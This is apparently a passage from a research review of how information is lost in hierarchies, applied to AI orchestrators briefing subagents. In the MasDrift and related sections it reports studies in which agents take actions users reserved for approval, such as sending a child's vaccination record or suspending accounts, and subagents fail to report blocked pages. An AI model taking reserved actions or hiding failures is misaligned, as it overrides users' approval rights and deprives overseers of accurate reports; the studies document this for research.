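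In *Administrative Feedback* (1973), Kaufman studied what leaders of nine federal bureaus learned about their subordinates. Besides ordinary reports, leaders could learn from inspections, personal contacts and outside complaints. Kaufman found that they generally received enough information to discover when subordinates were not following policy. A subordinate may well have slanted a report, but the leaders did not depend on that report alone. China's leaders had far fewer other sources in 1959. The government controlled the press and had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices might have revealed the shortage, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

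### Applying the two questions

None of these studies tested the two questions directly, so the answers in this table are judgments.

| Finding | Gone if both wanted the same thing? | Gone if room and attention had no limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials inflate the harvest | Yes | No |
| Workers keep bad news from a superior they distrust | Mostly | No |
| Managers keep back ideas that would make work for them | Mostly | Yes |
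| Distant approvers give less weight to a loan officer's judgment | Probably not | Mostly |
| Students' summaries lean toward the listener's view | Probably not | Probably |

The harvest figures are the clearest case of interest-driven distortion, because an accurate figure would have taken no more space than a false one, and some officials had it on file.

The ideas held back at the consumer goods company get a yes, or close to it, in both columns. If follow-up questions took no time, the managers would have no reason to avoid them. If the managers valued the company's gain as highly as their own time, they would hold back only the ideas that weren't worth the time.

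At the bank, an approver in another city who shared the loan officer's aims still would not know what a 5 for professionalism meant. A long conversation with the officer might explain it, so this is mostly compression loss. The answer is "probably not" rather than "no" because officers may also put less effort into judgments for strangers.

The students' summaries are the hardest to attribute to one cause. Students who summarized the talk after 12 minutes had as much room for a fair account as those who did so immediately, but they remembered the talk less clearly. Better memory would probably have kept their summaries accurate. But poor memory alone would have produced errors in both directions, and these errors leaned toward what the partner believed. The students may have wanted to please their partners, but if that were the whole explanation, the immediate summaries should have leaned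 just as far.

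## Whether the loss compounds with every tier

Williamson's formula multiplies the shares that survive each successive link, as in the earlier example of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. This assumes that the loss at the second link doesn't depend on the loss at the first.

That may be wrong, because some instructions are easier to lose than others. Suppose 10 of the director's 100 instructions are hard to convey, such as the reason for an inspection, and the manager forgets all ten. Suppose also that the worker would have missed five if told all 100. If those five are among the ten the manager forgot, the worker loses nothing more and 90 instructions get through. If they are five different ones, only 85 do. This difference is small with two links, but over many links it determines whether instructions keep getting lost or the losses level off, leaving a set that reliably gets through.

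### Seventy approvals

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known version of the multiplication argument in their 1973 book *Implementation*, about a federal program to create jobs in Oakland, California. They counted 70 points at which somebody had to agree before the program could go ahead. Even if each agreement is 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 95% each, it is less than 3%.

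This result means something different from Williamson's because an approval is a yes or a no. About half of such programs would fail completely, whereas a firm that loses half of its control still carries out about half of what its director wants. But the lesson for hierarchies is similar, and Hupe (2011) states it in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*: the more links there are between intentions and results, the less likely the two are to match. Hupe found this claim still common among policymakers, although researchers had hardly examined it since Elinor Bowen criticized it in 1982.

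Bowen argued that Pressman and Wildavsky had used only part of probability theory, since officials who are refused can ask again. If each approval is only 80% likely, the chance of getting all 70 on the first attempt is about one in six million. If officials can make up to four independent attempts at each, the chance of any single approval rises to 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 89%.

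Decisions can also depend on each other. Once the first few agencies have agreed, others may join because they don't want to be left out. If each of the first ten approvals is 99% likely, and their example raises the likelihood of each of the other 60 to 99.9%, the program has an 85% chance of getting all 70. It would have a 49% chance if every approval were 99% likely. Officials can bundle several approvals into one decision, or drop the parts of a policy that need the most approvals.

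Bowen's reply shows that the pessimistic result depends on its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often programs succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reexamined the model and found no empirical basis for the probabilities Pressman and Wildavsky used. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies.

Trying again helps less when a message is garbled than when an approval is refused. An official who is refused knows it and can ask again, but the water company's director never learns that the reason for the inspection got lost, so has no cause to repeat it. A second attempt also helps only if it can turn out differently, and a manager who always leaves out reasons will leave them out again.

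### Errors that add up or get repaired

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller proposed a different pattern in 1980. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe it, errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain, so ten links produce ten times the error of one. They reject this pattern, arguing that a link can't lose what an earlier link has already lost, so a constant percentage applies only to what is still correct. The two patterns give similar results when the loss per link is small. At 1% per link, ten links lose 9.6% by multiplication and 10% by addition. At 10% per link, they lose 65% by multiplication and 100% by addition.

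Marris and Mueller's other idea was that monitoring could stop errors from building up. They wrote the difference between the message that one level sends and the version that the level below receives as

X_L − X_(L+1) = (b − 1)X_(L+1) + μ_L.

X_(L+1) is the message from the higher level, X_L is the version received below, and μ_L is a random slip. If b is 1, these slips are the only distortion. Marris and Mueller thought that effective monitoring could push b below 1, and concluded that organizations can grow without limit and stay efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that a b below 1 would make a copy more faithful than its original, which monitoring cannot achieve.

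The loss grows with each tier if every manager has only the previous version to work from. But monitoring usually draws on other sources too. A director can visit the pumps, and a worker can read the director's original email. If such checks repair half of the accumulated loss before each new link adds its own, the total levels off.

The table compares four patterns that all lose 10% at the first link. The figures are the share of the original message that survives.

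| What happens at each link | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It loses 10% of what is left | 90% | 81% | 73% | 35% |
| It loses 10% of the original | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Checks repair half of the earlier loss, then it loses 10% of the original | 90% | 85% | 83% | 80% |
| Only the first link loses anything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An experiment with a single handover can't distinguish these patterns. Even three links, the number that Anthropic's default allows between the main agent and the lowest subagent, leave between 70% and 90% of the original, depending on the pattern. Depth matters a great deal for a ministry with ten links, but in a shallow system of agents the quality of the first handover may matter more.

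### Sudden collapse

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think control can also hold steady for a long time and then collapse. Their simulation follows one superior and one subordinate through 100 rounds of decisions. Both are honest, and the superior is limited only by the available information. In each round, the superior uses the latest report to give orders and ask for the next report. A little random noise garbles both the request and the report sent in reply, and the subordinate volunteers some extra information.

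At first they assumed that the quality of an answer was proportional to the quality of the request. Control went up and down but never collapsed. They considered this unrealistic, so they raised the quality of the request to the power of 1.2, which makes a poor request do more than proportional damage to the answer. They justified the change with experiments in the tradition of Bartlett, which suggest that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. In eight of ten runs, control then collapsed quickly and permanently, at unpredictable times. It also collapsed in the other two when the simulation continued past 100 rounds.

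A simplified version without random noise shows why the exponent matters. Let x be the quality of the superior's information, where 1 is perfect. Suppose 95% of the answer survives garbling and the subordinate volunteers another 0.06. In the proportional version, information in the next round is

0.95x + 0.06,

up to a maximum of 1. After a bad round that leaves x at 0.90, it rises to 0.915 and keeps rising until it is perfect again. With the exponent, information in the next round is

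0.95x^1.2 + 0.06.

If x is above about 0.92, it still recovers. Below that, it gets worse every round, slowly at first, until it settles near 0.19. A short run of bad luck can therefore push the pair below the level from which they can recover.

This shows that a collapse is possible, but not that real organizations are close to one. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that the model proves nothing, and they added the exponent after the version without it did not produce a collapse. The superior in their model also ignores all earlier reports, whereas a real director who kept last month's report might notice that a pump had disappeared from this month's.

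The simulation provides even less evidence about tiers, because it models a single link over time. The paper extends the result to a whole chain by assuming that losses multiply, which is the point in dispute. It also predicts the same collapse in partnerships where nobody gives orders, because the partners still have to ask each other for information. If so, removing tiers would not prevent the collapse.

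An orchestrator that sends out several rounds of subagents could fall into the same loop, since it writes each new brief from the previous reports. The closest experiments with language models don't test this, because their messages travel in only one direction.

### Retelling by language models

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, they compared the result with the original and used another model to check how many of the original's facts the result still supported.

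One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after stone slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The item was translated back and forth between English and Thai. After two rounds it was nearly intact. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. By the fiftieth, the bus was the victim and the $50,000 was compensation. The main change in the last fifty rounds was that the bus became a small car. The number survived all 100 rounds, unlike most numbers in Bartlett's experiments, but it no longer referred to the value of the wrecked car.

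On the news texts, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, so there is no single rate of loss per link, even for one model. When two models shared the work on the Thai chain, the result was better than the weaker model's alone and worse than the stronger model's. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and a delegation hierarchy has far fewer than 100 links, so the rates don't carry over to current systems. The experiment shows only that loss can build up in a chain even when no one in it has a career reason to distort the message.

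How fast a message drifts also depends on the agents' instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, repeated an earlier experiment in which 15 agents passed a message along a chain, each instructed to be as accurate as possible. When the researchers removed that instruction, the meaning of the message drifted significantly faster. They found no statistically significant difference between chains without an instruction and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

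The estimated difference between uninstructed models and models trying to be wrong was about four times as large as the difference between the accurate and uninstructed chains, but it was not significant because the estimate was much less precise. This result therefore doesn't show that uninstructed models are as careless as models trying to be wrong. The researchers also measured how similar the messages were in meaning, which doesn't show whether a lost detail mattered. Still, the effect of the accuracy instruction is clear enough that Williamson's constant can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

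### From "may" to "is"

A message can keep all of its facts and still lose its uncertainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A language model asked only to paraphrase the sentence named the disease as the cause. A doctor who read the paraphrase might start treating the wrong illness.

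The researchers tested five models on 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it for ordinary readers. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Its judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did.

Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models made sentences more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain. Even the largest versions tested changed the certainty of 46% to 70% of scientific findings when they rewrote them as news. People who wrote news stories about the same findings changed the certainty of 24% of them, though they had other information and other goals.

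To see whether the changes build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each one with the original. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first version, and later ones added little, as in the last row of the table above. With medical sentences, the share that had become more certain kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain stayed about the same.

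Claude's medical sentences did not follow the constant-share pattern either. If each paraphrase had hardened 20% of the sentences that were still intact, 67% would have changed after five. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the expressions of doubt that are easiest to lose disappear first. The medical texts contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per word as the scientific ones, and their losses may have continued because there were more left to remove. Belem and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

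The result resembles uncertainty absorption, but lack of space doesn't fully explain it. The models had far more room than they needed, and the slant toward certainty remained when the researchers compared versions of similar length. The researchers also found no sign that models strengthen claims they already believe. They suggest that the models may have learned to write confidently from their training texts, or that later training may have rewarded decisive answers. Either would make this a learned reporting bias, but the study did not test models before and after training, so the cause is still unknown.

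### Mistakes that travel intact

The message in all of these chains gets worse because each link changes it, but a mistake can also spread because the links copy it faithfully. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault near the start of a chain of arithmetic steps and counted how many later steps went wrong. The chains had three to seven steps, all carried out by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study tested five kinds of fault: a failed tool, a vague instruction, misleading material in the model's context, conflicting results and an action taken too early.

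| Steps in the chain | Later steps spoiled by a tool failure | By a vague instruction | By each of the other three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

When a tool failed, the model detected the failure and calculated the sum itself, so later steps were unaffected. The three faults in the last column spoiled every later step. The effect of vague instructions was between these two extremes. In a separate test with the same chain, the model guessed the intended operation correctly about 30% of the time. When it guessed wrong, the later steps used the wrong number.

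Longer chains therefore had more spoiled steps, but not because each link added a new loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase comes from the design, in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a real hierarchy, some tasks would not depend on the faulty result.

The differences between faults are more informative than the growth. They mostly persisted when the researchers presented the same arithmetic as a loan application passing through four roles in a bank, although in that version the model recovered from only 70% of tool failures. In the arithmetic chain, retrying repaired none of the three faults in the last column, because each fault was still there at the next attempt. Bowen's officials could improve their chances by asking again only because a later attempt might turn out differently.

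Chen and colleagues also tested what it takes to correct such a mistake. When they gave the model a trustworthy value from before the fault and invited it to fix any problem, it recovered in 67% of cases. With the same invitation but no trustworthy value, it recovered in 8%, no better than usual. The comparison uses only 24 pairs of cases, but the difference is large. This result supports a limited version of Marris and Mueller's idea, in which a later tier can undo earlier errors if it has evidence that did not come through the chain.

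### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

How fast errors build up also depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction. In the earlier example of six officials who each added three percentage points to a figure, the total error was 18 points. If each had been wrong by three points at random, up or down, some errors would have cancelled, and the typical total would have been 3 × √6, or about seven points.

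Cancelling helps even more when several people report side by side. Suppose a number of managers estimate how ready the company is for the storms. Each estimate contains the same slant, b, and an independent random error of typical size σ. If the director averages N estimates, the typical error is

√(b² + σ²/N).

If managers share a slant of three points and each also makes random errors of ten, one manager's estimate is typically off by 10.4 points, the average of ten estimates by 4.4, and the average of a hundred by 3.2. Averaging more estimates cannot bring the typical error below three points.

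When Belem and colleagues told the models not to change the certainty of the original, along with two other instructions about accuracy, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often. But they still changed it in about 40% of scientific sentences. Removing most of the slant helps someone who forms an overall impression from many reports, but it does little for someone who has to act on a single report.

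Ten subagents that run on the same model probably share its biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten human managers with different habits. *The PIMMUR Principles* similarly warns that in simulated societies, copies of one model can reach a consensus that merely reflects the model's bias.

Averaging also works only when the workers report on the same thing. If ten workers each inspect different pumps and one leaves the locked gate out of the report, the other nine reports can't correct the omission, even if they are complete.

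### Chains and real hierarchies

There is little direct evidence from systems with three or more real tiers of agents. Chen and colleagues simulated the handovers with a single model and left a test with separate agents to future work. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that consistency fell from 87% in two-step pipelines to 24% in ten-step pipelines, which is close to a constant loss per step. But this is a company paper that promotes the author's own remedy, and the standard deviation for ten steps was almost as large as the average.

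A chain of paraphrases is an imperfect substitute for a delegation hierarchy, partly because paraphrasing one sentence is too easy. Each link in Belem and colleagues' experiment received one sentence and returned one sentence. A manager has to turn ten pages into one, and an orchestrator may have to combine reports from twenty subagents, so both must leave things out. When Belem and colleagues had the models summarize or rewrite whole scientific abstracts, certainty increased three to eleven times as often as it decreased. This slant was much stronger than in single sentences, although the researchers had not checked this measurement as thoroughly against human judgment.

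Passing on an order differs even more from paraphrasing. A manager who receives a general order should divide it up and add the details each worker needs, rather than repeat it word for word. A measure of similarity to the original would count those useful additions as distortion.

In other ways a retelling chain is harsher than a real hierarchy, because its members see only the previous version and can't ask what it meant. A subagent can open the project's files and see that an instruction makes no sense, and an orchestrator can go back to the subagent with a question. A retelling chain leaves out both the pressure to condense and the chance to check, so its rate of loss could be lower or higher than a real hierarchy's.

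## What is lost when an orchestrator briefs a subagent

An orchestrator writes a new message rather than repeating the one it received, as each member of a retelling chain does. It therefore has to predict which parts of its context the subagent will need. The subagent can't correct a bad prediction, because it doesn't know what the orchestrator left out. For the same reason, the worker at the water company never asked about the flood.

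A subagent can notice a missing goal more easily than a missing prohibition. It can't start work without a goal, so it will probably look for one. But if the orchestrator leaves out a prohibition, the task still looks complete.

Developers know that thin briefs cause trouble. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a web research system, subagents that received only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the orchestrator had already confirmed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to state the exact question, the permitted sources, tools and actions, the format of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This list omits the reason for the task, so a manager could follow the advice and still not tell the worker about the flood, unless it came up under the criteria for success.

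A capable subagent can't be relied on to fill in what a vague instruction leaves out. When Chen and colleagues repeated the arithmetic-chain test from *OrchestraBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from a vague instruction in 33% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 20% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10%. Each model had only 30 runs, so the order could be due to chance, but the largest model showed no advantage.

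### Searching for the wrong thing

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether handing searches to subagents makes answers more accurate. Each request was for several separate facts of one kind: the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, the growth rates of national economies, or the launch years of products. Some facts dated from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the point where their training data ends, so a model might remember them. Others dated from after the cutoff, so the model had to look them up.

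The researchers compared four arrangements. In one, the model had no search tool, and in another, a single agent did all the searching. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator that could not search had to send every item to a subagent. Under optional delegation, it could also answer from memory. The subagents were copies of the same model. The table shows average accuracy across the four sets of questions and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

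| Arrangement | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did not reduce accuracy on average for older facts, but it reduced accuracy by nine points for newer ones. A shortage of searches is unlikely to be the reason, because with five books to look up, the single agent could make ten searches, while the orchestrator could call ten subagents with two searches each. However, the single agent could use more than two searches on a difficult book, while each subagent was limited to two.

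Individual models varied widely around the averages. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Qwen did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons. Optional delegation did worst partly because orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, and some of those answers were wrong.

The orchestrators also added details to their briefs. The requests about books listed titles without saying they were books. One was *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. GPT-5 told its subagent to find "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its answer. For another 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked for the year of a song by the band Lord Huron, and the subagent correctly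 replied 2015.

In these two cases, the subagents received everything in the original request, including the exact titles and the need to find a year. Williamson's compliance parameter describes a message that shrinks at each link, but these messages grew. A false addition can do more harm than an omission. If GPT-5 had passed on only the title, the subagent might have settled on the novel it kept finding. With the word "film" in its instructions, it had reason to ignore the novel, and it couldn't tell that GPT-5, not the user, had added the word.

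Additions like these are often useful. When GPT-5 specified the type of work under forced delegation, it was right for 93% of the older books but only 6% of the newer ones. When it worked alone, it also guessed the type in its first searches for newer books, and 63% of those guesses were right. A single agent can recover from a bad guess more easily because it can still see the user's list and its earlier results. If the first four titles turn out to be novels, the fifth probably is too, but a subagent given only one title can't make that inference.

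### Failures that nobody reports

Delegation also made it harder to recover when a web page would not open. Websites refused 13% of the single agents' attempts to open a page, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents still answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% and 52% for the two kinds of team. The teams may have met refusals on harder items, but Stojanovska and colleagues also found a more direct cause. One orchestrator told its subagent to get growth rates from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not report the failure, so the orchestrator kept writing briefs that ran into the same block.

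Even a correct report does not always help. A gpt-oss subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators questioned or rejected at most 0.3% of correct answers. More often, they sent out the same task again, which they did after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones.

The researchers tried two fixes. They first told models not to repeat equivalent searches. The share of repeats fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen but rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. They then told subagents to report any page they couldn't open. On the 2025 growth rates, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation, still far below the 0.89 it scored alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss's score from 0.73 to 0.64 with forced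 delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 with optional delegation.

They did not test a ban on adding details, which would also have removed helpful ones. For example, one subagent found the right book called *Sebring* because the orchestrator had added the author's name.

The experiment used short lists of unrelated facts, not the long tasks where delegation should help most. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may guess less. But the tasks were simple, and the orchestrators could have avoided the wrong guesses by copying the user's words.

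### Prohibitions that disappear

A lost prohibition can do much more harm than a wrong release year. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which a user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, the agents are allowed to check a batch of payments but not to issue them. They have the tools for both, and nobody tries to trick them.

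In one task, a user wanted a child's vaccination record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top orchestrator passed this on correctly, including an order not to send anything, but one supervisor below it forwarded an empty message. A worker who received that message inferred the goal from its subtask, but not the condition that a nurse review the record first, and sent the record to the school. A second worker with the same empty message sent the record again. In the other half of the team, which received the order, the agents stopped at a draft and asked for approval.

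Xu and colleagues measured how common such failures are by comparing hierarchies of different heights, in which every supervisor directed two agents. A language model judged whether the user's restriction reached the workers intact. The table gives averages over five models.

| Tiers of agents | Tasks completed | Restriction weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.9% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
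| 3 | 98.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% |

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. The rate rose steeply with each tier, although restrictions did not get lost more often. Even in the tallest hierarchies, 72% of the losses occurred at the first handover. This resembles the pattern in which only the first link loses anything, and it contradicts Williamson's assumption of a constant loss at every link. Every brief had to include a heading for the user's restrictions, so a system without that heading might do worse.

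Lost restrictions can't fully explain why agents overstep in taller hierarchies, although Xu and colleagues conclude that these hierarchies give agents more opportunities to act on a restriction that has already been lost. In the tallest hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3%. The judge missed about one in six losses in a check against human labels, far too few to explain the difference. Most of these workers apparently had the restriction and took the reserved action anyway. Taller teams also had more chances to overstep because they used their tools more, averaging 69 calls per task in the tallest hierarchies and 15 in the shortest.

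The brief seems to matter more when a strong model directs weaker ones. The next table averages results across four hierarchies, one of which used specialized roles. Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol and Nano is the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, both with reasoning turned off.

| Top orchestrator | All other agents | Restriction weakened or lost | Reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
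| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol often omitted or softened the restriction, but Sol workers rarely overstepped anyway. Nano workers overstepped much more often under Sol than under another Nano. Someone who tested only Sol would have missed this problem.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also found that summaries of an agent's own history tend to keep the objective and drop what the agent must not do. When two models received the same faulty summary of a task that involved suspending user accounts, one asked for approval and the other suspended five accounts at once.

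*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Li and Wang, based on a bank's rules, in which the loss of policy-related facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. Some of that loss may have occurred in the subagents' reports rather than the orchestrator's briefs, since the prompts in *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) show that the orchestrator saw only written reports of its subagents' work.

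### From a requirement to a remark

A brief can also mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up tasks in which one model identified a missing approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do. In one case, the handoff described the missing security approval as a formality to complete later. The third model acknowledged the gap but asked to send the document anyway.

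When the handoff stated the restriction in full, no model took a forbidden action. When the second model left the question of approval to the next agent, 76.7% of handoffs weakened or lost the restriction, and 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened, and added the order to stop, the missing condition, who could approve the action, and what to do in the meantime. This reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, the order to stop was enough by itself, while naming only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. The orchestrator therefore needs to tell the subagent both that an approval is missing and what that means for its work.

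These rates don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because the researchers deliberately created the conditions that weakened the handoffs, such as a looming deadline. They also told the third model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it.

### Handing over the whole context

An orchestrator can avoid choosing what to pass on by passing on its whole context, as a fork does. But that context may include conclusions the orchestrator has since abandoned. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether these conclusions mislead the subagent.

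In one task, the subagent has to identify the largest category in a list of expenses that shows $70 for groceries and $115 for dining. A correct note from the parent agent lists dining as the largest, while an outdated one, written before the last dining bills came in, lists groceries. The subagent can always ignore both notes and add up the bills.

The researchers gave the subagent either the list alone, the list with the correct note, or the list with the correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated note. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 models of different sizes (in billions of parameters) on this task and a similar counting task. The last column comes from a separate test without the correct note.

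| Model size | Evidence alone | With the correct note | With the correct note and 32 outdated copies | With 32 outdated copies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| 1.7 | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
| 4 | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| 8 | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| 14 | 80% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did clearly worse with the full set of notes than with the evidence alone. The outdated notes also misled the smallest model, but the correct note helped it just as much. The three largest models handled the full set well. Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable range of model sizes a "danger band".

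The last column shows that the larger models coped by comparing the outdated note with the correct one. Without the correct note, all four models tested mostly relied on the outdated one, even though they could have checked it against the bills. A large model may therefore be safe from its parent's mistake only after the parent has corrected it. Copying the whole context would not have helped with *The Calamity Club* if GPT-5 had written in its notes that it was a film.

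The danger band is less certain. With one copy of the outdated note instead of 32, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 24 points higher than with the evidence alone. But when the parent wrote its own notes, even one copy harmed this model. The harm came from the addition task, not the counting task, and disappeared when the outdated notes came first instead of last. No model was clearly worse off on two sets of more realistic questions. In a second family of models, Llama, even the largest one tested was harmed when the addition was hard enough. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

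Hu and Ramachandran recommend passing on a selection of notes, which gave the best average results. But they made the selection themselves, already knowing which note was correct. A real orchestrator would have to work out which note was correct, so it would still have to predict what the subagent needs.

### How much of this is authority leakage

Much of Downs's account of officials who reinterpret orders to suit themselves applies here. GPT-5 received a list of titles with no explanation, decided what kind of work each one was, and included that interpretation in its order to the subagent. Like a junior official, the subagent had only that interpretation to work from.

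Unlike Downs's climbers, GPT-5 had nothing to gain, in its case from looking for a film. It seems to have replaced something unfamiliar with something it knew, such as the Lord Huron song, which is closer to what Bartlett's participants did.

The lost prohibitions look more like self-interest, because dropping them makes it easier to finish the job. Xu and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes Sol's tendency to overstep to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, as an ambitious official might. But this explains a worker acting without permission better than an orchestrator leaving a restriction out of a brief. The benchmark counted only restrictions that became weaker, so it can't show whether orchestrators made others too strict. When Xu and colleagues had supervisors pass down a list of permitted actions that each could shorten but not extend,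 the supervisors failed to predict what the workers would need and cut so much that task completion fell by up to 36 points.

Lack of space doesn't explain these losses either. The request about the vaccination record is about 40 words long, so any supervisor could have copied it in full. Giving the agents the same aims or more room would probably not have prevented the empty message or the search for a film. The most likely causes are simple mistakes and habits from training. An orchestrator with a hundred pages of context would also have to leave most of it out, so compression loss would add to these errors.

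## What is lost when subagents report back

Two subagents can both report truthfully and still tell their orchestrator nothing useful. Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely in each case. Asked how likely it is that the right connector arrived, each agent truthfully answers 50%, whichever connector it knows about. If the agents had named the connectors instead, the orchestrator could have compared them and known whether the order was correct.

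The agents passed on their doubts and left out only the evidence, so this loss differs from uncertainty absorption. Lack of room can't explain it, because a connector's name takes up no more space than a percentage. The water company would have the same problem if one worker measured the height of the motors, another looked up the likely water line, and the manager asked each only for the chance that the motors would flood.

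### Measuring what the reports leave out

Chu and Shen measure such losses with a penalty on forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and it happens, the penalty is −ln p. The penalty for a 50% forecast is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether or not the event happens, and a correct forecast made with certainty has no penalty.

Let Y be the right answer, S what all the agents know, and U everything they have seen privately. P* stands for the probabilities that the agents would report if they made no mistakes. The reporting loss is the extra penalty for someone who has to decide from the reports instead of the evidence:

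H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the evidence would still add for someone who has already read the reports. In the connector example, the reports leave ln 2 of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is ln 2, or one bit, which is all the information in the answer. By the data processing inequality, the loss is never negative. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) mentions a version for any summary M of a full record, where H stands for the record and the loss is I(Y; H | M).

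Reporting only probabilities is sometimes enough. Suppose a shared inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1, and three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent multiplies the shared odds by 7/3 and reports 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra copies and leaves 343 to 9, or 97.4%. Someone with the raw readings would calculate the same figure, so the reporting loss is zero. This works because the sensors err independently, whereas the two connectors are informative only in combination.

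Chu and Shen tested both situations with small language models. In the sensor task, combining the reports of two Qwen models in this way gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. In another task, one agent knew what an order required and the other knew a product's specifications, such as its connector type and capacity. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents forwarded the specifications instead, a model that read them was right in all 60. Better estimates would not have helped, because the Qwen models had already reported exactly the right probabilities.

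### Knowing which fact to send

Chu and Shen call this first requirement sufficiency, meaning that a message must contain enough information to make the decision. But the sender also has to select the relevant evidence, and the reader has to use it correctly.

In a test of selection, one agent had an error code and another had a repair manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 16 or 64 codes. If the agent with the manual doesn't know the code, it has to send every entry, which takes 64 bits for 64 codes. If the other agent sends the code first, the exchange takes only six bits for the code and one for the answer. With delivered messages limited to 64 tokens, the Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when one agent sent the code first, and 74 when the agent with the manual had to send what it could without knowing the code. When both agents knew the code from the start, either method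 gave 100 correct answers.

The reason for the director's inspection plays the same role as the error code. Without it, a worker would have to describe everything about the pumps to be sure of including the height of the motors. So the brief causes some of the omissions in a report.

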